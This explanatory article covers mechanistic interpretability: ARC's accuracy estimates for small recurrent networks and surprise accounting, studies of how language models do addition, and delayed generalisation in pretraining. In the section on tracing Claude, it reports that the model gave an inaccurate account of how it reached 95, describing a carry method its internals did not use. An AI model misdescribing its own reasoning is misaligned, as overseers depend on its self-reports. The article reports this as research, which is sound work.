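ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, and each number they read updates a hidden state, which has one activation for each neuron. With d neurons and n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the equations are

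h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Ahₜ + Bxₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1

logits = Chₙ

The matrix A holds the d² weights between neurons, B holds the d input weights, and C holds the nd output weights. There are no biases. A network with two neurons and two numbers therefore has 10 parameters, one with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with 16 neurons and ten numbers has 432.

The network's inputs are random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so researchers can't run it on every possible input the way they did for modular addition.

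### Ten weights

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the trained 10-parameter network led to a hand-built version that is always right. Call its neurons u and v, and their values after the second step u′ and v′:

u = ReLU(x₀), v = ReLU(−x₀)

u′ = ReLU(−u + v + x₁), v′ = ReLU(u − v − x₁)

logit for position 0 = u′ − v′, logit for position 1 = v′ − u′

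Suppose the numbers are 0.5 and then 2. After the first step, u is 0.5 and v is 0. In the second step, u′ = ReLU(−0.5 + 2) = 1.5 and v′ = ReLU(0.5 − 2) = 0. The logits are 1.5 and −1.5, so the network outputs position 0, which holds the smaller number. This always works because u − v equals x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative, so the logit for position 0 is x₁ − x₀.

The trained network has the same arrangement of signs but less tidy weights. ARC first rescaled its neurons to make the input weights exactly 1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The second step is then

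u′ = ReLU(−αu + βv + x₁), v′ = ReLU(γu − δv − x₁)

where α and δ are positive and at most 1, and β and γ are at least 1. The logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0 is Qv′ − Pu′, for two positive constants P and Q. This difference should be negative when x₁ is the larger number and positive when x₀ is.

A ReLU follows a straight line on each side of zero, so the difference is a linear function within each of six regions. Three of them cover positive values of x₀:

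| Value of x₁ | Active neurons | Logit for 1 minus logit for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Above γx₀ | u′ | P(αx₀ − x₁) |
| Between αx₀ and γx₀ | Both | (Pα + Qγ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| Below αx₀ | v′ | Q(γx₀ − x₁) |

The first and last rows always give the right sign. In the first row, for example, x₁ is larger than x₀ and αx₀ is not, so the difference is negative. The middle region contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer has to change. The network's answer changes exactly there only if the coefficients Pα + Qγ and P + Q are equal. In the trained network they agree to within about one part in 2,048.

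On a graph of x₁ against x₀, that small mismatch tilts the network's boundary away from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network gets a pair wrong only if the pair falls in the thin wedge between the two lines, or in a similar wedge for negative numbers. Pairs of bell-curve numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is (2/4,096)/(2π), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured.

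### Estimating accuracy without running the network

That calculation is what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the network's accuracy from its weights instead of inferring it from a sample of answers. ARC treats the estimate itself as the explanation. Some estimates are nearly worthless, such as guessing that a network choosing among ten answers will be right 10% of the time, so ARC judges them in two ways.

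The first is to compare the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on N random inputs and counting the right answers. If the true accuracy is 95.3%, as it is for the 432-parameter network, the typical error is

√(0.953 × 0.047/N)

or about 2.1 percentage points for 100 inputs and 0.2 for 10,000. Each input takes about 2,900 multiplications. A mechanistic method that used as many multiplications as 100 runs would therefore have to come within about 2.1 points. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over networks trained with different seeds or, more cheaply, over copies of one network with noise added to the weights. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice, some mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling at any budget. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

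The 10-parameter network passes this test easily, because a few operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to match.

The second measure is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits. Checking a fact that was equally likely to be false adds one bit. In ARC's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, but an OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half. Checking this brings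 the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise in the outputs, because either a statement or its negation must be true.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose its weights. The tally for the 10-parameter network follows.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
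| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Whether the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the two middle regions | 22 |
| Surprise left over | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

The third check seems redundant because the coefficients in the outer regions differ by a factor of α, β, γ or δ, and the second check has already compared these factors with 1. Without the third check, the total would be about 36 bits. But nobody has measured the other side of the comparison. ARC considers 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make the middle coefficients almost equal, so even here the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

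### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. It already has too many regions for ARC to accept a region-by-region check as an explanation. The researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle similar regions together. Their estimates roughly match the results of sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used the analysis to build a version by hand that has 99.99% accuracy.

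In the 432-parameter network, which reads ten numbers, the count of regions is out of reach because it grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC therefore looked for features, as researchers do in larger networks, and found five neurons with simple connections. After rescaling, and with small weights ignored, each new number x updates them like this:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

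new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

The right-hand sides use the values from the previous step. The equations are easier to read with the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, which shows that a ReLU can compare two numbers and keep the larger. The table shows what happens when the first five numbers are 2, 4, 6, 3 and 1.

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
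|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step (or zero, if all were negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum. Each of the other three neurons holds a maximum minus the latest number. In the last row, adding back the latest number, 1, gives maxima of 6, 6 and 4 for neurons 7, 6 and 1. Neuron 7 covers every number so far. Neuron 6 leaves out the 3, which doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out the 6, so its maximum is 4, the second-largest number.

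ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. They are useful for the task because omitting a number lowers the maximum only when that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. But this network uses 22 neurons and 726 weights. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be a direct copy of the design.

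The other 11 neurons remain unexplained. The five above can be worked out in order, because each depends strongly only on itself and others in the group. Most of the remaining neurons connect strongly to many others, so there is no obvious place to start. The researchers also haven't matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The formulas are approximate, and their errors become more serious in neurons that build on several others. ARC has therefore been unable to use what it knows to estimate the network's accuracy well, and has set this as an open challenge.

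### What readers found

Two people posted partial answers in the comments. The first, replying to ARC, studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their input from the rest of the network is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% for some subsets. The commenter had only a partial account of how the network's weights produce this pattern, and had not yet worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

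Martin Keane found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%, and that almost any ablation greatly lowered it. According to Keane, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network processes the list, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

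Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, using correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed ones. In response, Keane worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and all the later steps combine into one matrix for each pair of positions. These matrices are simple. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94 to 98% of the variation in the logits, and when it comes second, a single direction accounts for 87 to 93%.

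This is a much fuller description than ARC's five neurons, but it does not yet explain the network's 95.3% accuracy. The network makes no mistakes when only the two largest numbers are present, so its errors must come from the other eight. An estimate based on those two alone would put the accuracy at 100%. Nobody seems to have published an estimate that meets ARC's challenge.

### Is the standard too strict?

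ARC's standard is in one respect less strict than formal proof. ARC considers formal proof unworkable for large networks because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts. Researchers making a mechanistic estimate may assume that two parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Similarly, we estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it.

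It is still a stricter standard than what most people mean by understanding. Someone could know exactly how a network is supposed to find the second-largest number without knowing how often small errors make the answer wrong. Sampling is also hard to beat on a network this small, since 10,000 runs take only about 29 million multiplications. Failing to beat it doesn't make the findings about the five neurons wrong.

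Sampling is much weaker at detecting rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs will almost certainly miss the failure, but an analysis of the weights might find it. ARC is mainly interested in such cases, and its *Competing with sampling* (2025) defends the goal as more concrete than ARC's earlier ones and closer to useful applications. The standard makes more sense for that purpose than as a definition of understanding, since an algorithm could meet it without teaching anyone anything. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

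Another difficulty with surprise accounting is that the count depends on which alternatives were possible, and there is no agreed list of alternatives for a trained network. For example, noticing an OR gate adds one bit to the count if the only alternative was an AND gate, but two bits if four kinds of gate were equally likely.

The standard is useful because it exposes gaps. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside introduction to the idea, welcomes it as an attempt to give mechanistic interpretability a clear goal. Keane's analysis illustrates why the field needs one. It explains high percentages of the variation, but what it was missing became clear only after a question about accuracy.

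### Starting from random weights

ARC has since turned to untrained networks. When it announced a public contest in June 2026, ARC wrote that good estimates are hard to design for even tiny trained networks. It hopes to find methods for random weights first and then adapt them to each step of training. Its researchers had already beaten sampling on wide random networks, but their methods broke down as the number of layers grew. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists deep, narrow and trained networks as open problems. The 432-parameter network is trained and narrow, and it applies its weights ten times in a row.

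Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed compute budget. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *Predicting a network without running*, by the entrant jamesrahenry, reports that carefully chosen samples did better than formulas alone. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's own tests, formulas did better in shallower networks, up to about 24 layers at a width of 64 and more than 48 at a width of 1,024.

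Nearly all the final reports disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments while a person directed and checked their work, and one entrant never opened a code editor.

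## What carries over to language models

Each network decoded so far learned a single task. A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting the next token in text, and it uses the same layers for grammar, facts and computer code. Addition is a good task for comparing the two, because researchers know how the small networks do it and can look for the same method in a large one. Ordinary addition has no modulus, so the task itself does not require circles.

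### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three open models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The transformer that adds modulo 113 also represents numbers as waves, but its frequencies have no connection with decimal digits. GPT-J's do. A wave with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave with a period of 10 gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a wave with a period of 100 and a straight line, and proposed that the activations for a number a are a weighted combination of nine values:

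a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that circles while moving steadily forwards traces a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

They tested it by moving activations from one sum to another, a method called activation patching. Suppose the model receives 20 + 59, and the researchers overwrite its activations for 20 with those for 36. If these activations carry the number, the logit for 95 should rise. In GPT-J, patching in the real activations raised the right logit by up to 8.34. Patching in the helix's approximation raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix therefore keeps most of what the model uses to add. It did worse than the nine directions at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the model probably represents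 other things about numbers too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds with a version of the clock. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. With 99% of its neurons fixed at their average values, the model could still complete 80% of the sums. Replacing the inputs to the remaining 1% with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of this performance. But the researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the helices for a and b, which is what would distinguish a clock from a pizza.

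### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, it kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the correct answer's logit. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough.

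Most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others may fire because the first number is even. Some neurons directly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern, and the model chooses the right answer because it fits the most patterns well. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by the type of pattern they respond to. They call the combination a bag of heuristics, which is neither a general algorithm nor a list of memorised answers.

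Removing all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the matching problems from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually reduced accuracy on other problems by less. The model still solved most of the matching problems because neurons of other types also supported the right answers. The 91% figure calls for some caution because the researchers defined the types after looking at the neurons, and a neuron qualified if its strongest inputs overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%.

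The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. The wave neuron in the network for addition modulo 113 looked like a mixture of categories when someone listed the numbers that excited it. Similarly, a wave with a period of 10 looks like a rule about last digits, and the peak of a wave with a period of 100 looks like a rule about a range. But a wave with a period of 100 that is high between 150 and 180 is equally high between 50 and 80, so a neuron that fires only in the upper range must also use something else, such as the straight line in the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use waves, but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

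### Following 36 + 59 through Claude

Anthropic's researchers traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the result in 2025 in the company's research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They described the model's activations with features learned by a second network, then drew a graph of which features influenced which. The graph has two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92.
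- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums that end in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path is precise enough alone, but together they determine the answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. It is also active in text that contains no explicit addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good causal evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, though it comes from a single citation.

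Claude's explanation of how it got 95 was wrong. When asked, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately.

### Six months after August

Research on small networks suggests a more specific prediction about how language models answer calendar questions. Adding months is addition modulo 12, and earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle. A model could therefore find the month six months after August by moving halfway around the circle to February.

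In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B uses another method. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same research, works through the addition on three of the circles that represent numbers in the model.

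| Period of the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These positions fit 4, 14, 24 and every other number that ends in 4. Circles with longer periods, up to 100, narrow the answer down to 14.

To test this account, Feucht and colleagues found the small part of the activations that carries the sum at layer 18 and moved it between prompts. Moving it from additions such as 6 + 8 into questions about months produced the month that matched the sum, here February, about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions. Moving it the other way produced 14, or sometimes 114, and never the name of a month. Across all the month questions, this gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, including answers exactly 100 too high. Sums of 9 and 21 also led to different numbers, though both correspond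 to September, which would not be expected if the model simply went round a circle of twelve months.

Most of the adding at this layer depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. They fall into groups, each with its own period, as the neurons of the modulo 113 transformer do. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, and on calendar questions about 17 of the 28 use one sum for each of the two numbers being added. For example, one neuron's first sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product is large when both respond, in which case the total also leaves a remainder of 1. This at least partly explains, in Llama, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J.

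Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. Most of the new errors involved two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods. Both tests left the other layers intact, so the result does not mean that 28 neurons can add by themselves.

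The researchers could also change the month in the model's answer by moving the sum around its circles, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. For this reason, Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". How the model converts 14 to February is also unknown, and other models may use different methods.

The small networks were a good guide to how Llama represents numbers but a poor one to which sum it calculates. A network trained only on addition modulo 12 never needs to represent the number 14. Llama has to add ordinary numbers anyway, and it uses the same neurons for calendar calculations.

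### Grokking when most text comes once

Grokking has a less clear meaning for language models. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, it trains on most passages about once, so there is no long period of training on examples it has already memorised. There is also no natural test set like the part of an addition table left out of training.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) adapted both halves of the definition of grokking. They used ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation by accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry, after a little extra training in following instructions.

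They report "local" grokking. The model memorised different groups of passages at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later. The delay was longer for groups memorised later. They did not find one moment at which the model had memorised all its data and a later one at which it generalised.

Two design choices weaken this result. A passage could count as memorised before the model had reached it in training, and Li and colleagues concede that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. Accuracy in any such group will rise at about that point, whatever the cause, so the length of the delays is more informative than the rise itself.

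Li and colleagues also tracked which experts the model used for each passage. After the loss had levelled off, different passages followed increasingly similar routes, and this similarity correlated strongly with test accuracy. But the comparison uses at most ten copies, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the extra training makes it unclear whether the delays come from pretraining, and that the earlier study had no proper split between training and test examples. They built one from pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A pair counts as exposed if its key phrase,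 here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appears word for word in the text used in the first 2,000 training steps.

In a model with 60 million parameters, accuracy on exposed pairs usually reached 80% before accuracy on unexposed pairs did. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the lag was between 100 and 900 steps, depending on the rule and the seed. Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally behaved the same way. The researchers compared each lag with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. For all five rules, the lag was larger than chance would explain in at least two seeds. A sixth rule showed no lag. The researchers selected these six from 67 sets of sentences by removing those that were too easy, too hard or otherwise unsuitable.

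The random splits rule out group size as the cause, but not a difference in difficulty. A phrase that appears in a limited sample of text probably contains more common words, and a model may learn those words sooner whether or not it has seen that exact phrase. Exposure also counted at any point in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had learned to judge the pair correctly. A stronger test would compare exposed and unexposed phrases whose words are equally common.

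Neither study found the long wait that made the original result striking, when accuracy on unseen examples stayed no better than guessing. Muckatira and colleagues note this difference and call their finding an analogue. "Delayed generalisation" describes both studies' results better than "grokking".

Arithmetic offers a more direct comparison. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics developed gradually. At every stage, removing the heuristics that applied to a problem sharply reduced accuracy, so the researchers found no sign that a later method had replaced an earlier one. They could not have detected a change before step 23,000.

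### Objections to small networks, and some replies

Critics of small-network research can point out that researchers choose tasks for which they expect to be able to decode the network. Decoding a network that does modular addition is weak evidence that researchers could decode how a model does a task like judging whether a request is harmful, for which nobody has a comparable mathematical theory.

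Nanda largely agrees. Reviewing his own paper on modular addition, he wrote that he had "semi-accidentally" picked a problem that people already cared about and that was unusually easy to decode, with a small model and a clean task. He is proud of the paper and thinks its main contribution was to prove that researchers can recover a non-trivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and that it also drew many people into the field. But he thinks people often overrate it and are too interested in the particular algorithm and the explanation of grokking.

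Another objection is that a small network usually learns a single method, while a large model combines several. Research on addition supports this. Claude estimates the size of a sum and finds its last digit in separate paths, and Llama 3 still solves most problems after a whole type of heuristic is removed. In such a model, a part can look unimportant when ablated simply because other parts do the same job.

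The methods have also spread less than the paper's fame might suggest. The compiler of one reading list for the field praised the paper as one of the most rigorous pieces of reverse-engineering, but wrote that nothing important had properly built on it. One reason may be that a Fourier transform needs inputs with a natural order, such as numbers or months. Grammar has no obvious equivalent, and Muckatira and colleagues had to look for delayed generalisation without knowing which circuit to measure.

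The work on Llama is the best evidence that studies of small networks can help explain language models. According to Goodfire, its researchers would not have found the 28 neurons without earlier work on how language models represent numbers as waves, and that work built partly on those studies. They kept the idea of waves but tested the other earlier ideas, and so discovered that Llama does not add modulo 12.

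### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The same disagreement has affected how researchers choose their projects. In late 2025, Nanda announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses research it can test on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for important safety problems. One such task might be to discover a secret that other researchers have trained a model to keep. A method that did no better than questioning the model would fail, even if it gave an elegant account of the model's internals.

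Nanda thinks large models are too complicated for interpretability to provide guarantees, such as that a model is not deceptive. He does not expect any other approach to provide them either. But he believes partial understanding can help people evaluate models, monitor them and investigate incidents.

Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field, and define the ambitious one as aiming for complete mechanistic understanding. The strongest reason to keep that goal is the possibility of rare failures. A proxy task tests a method on a failure that researchers already know how to produce, so success does not show that the method would find a failure nobody has thought of.

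Either side can cite ARC's 432-parameter network. If years of progress have not produced a full account of a network that small, a plan that depends on fully decoding a model with billions of parameters looks unrealistic. But the network is also small enough for researchers to check easily whether a new method leaves anything unexplained, which is very hard in a large model. To show progress, the pragmatic programme therefore needs methods that beat simpler alternatives on realistic tasks, while the ambitious one needs explanations that stay complete as networks grow.
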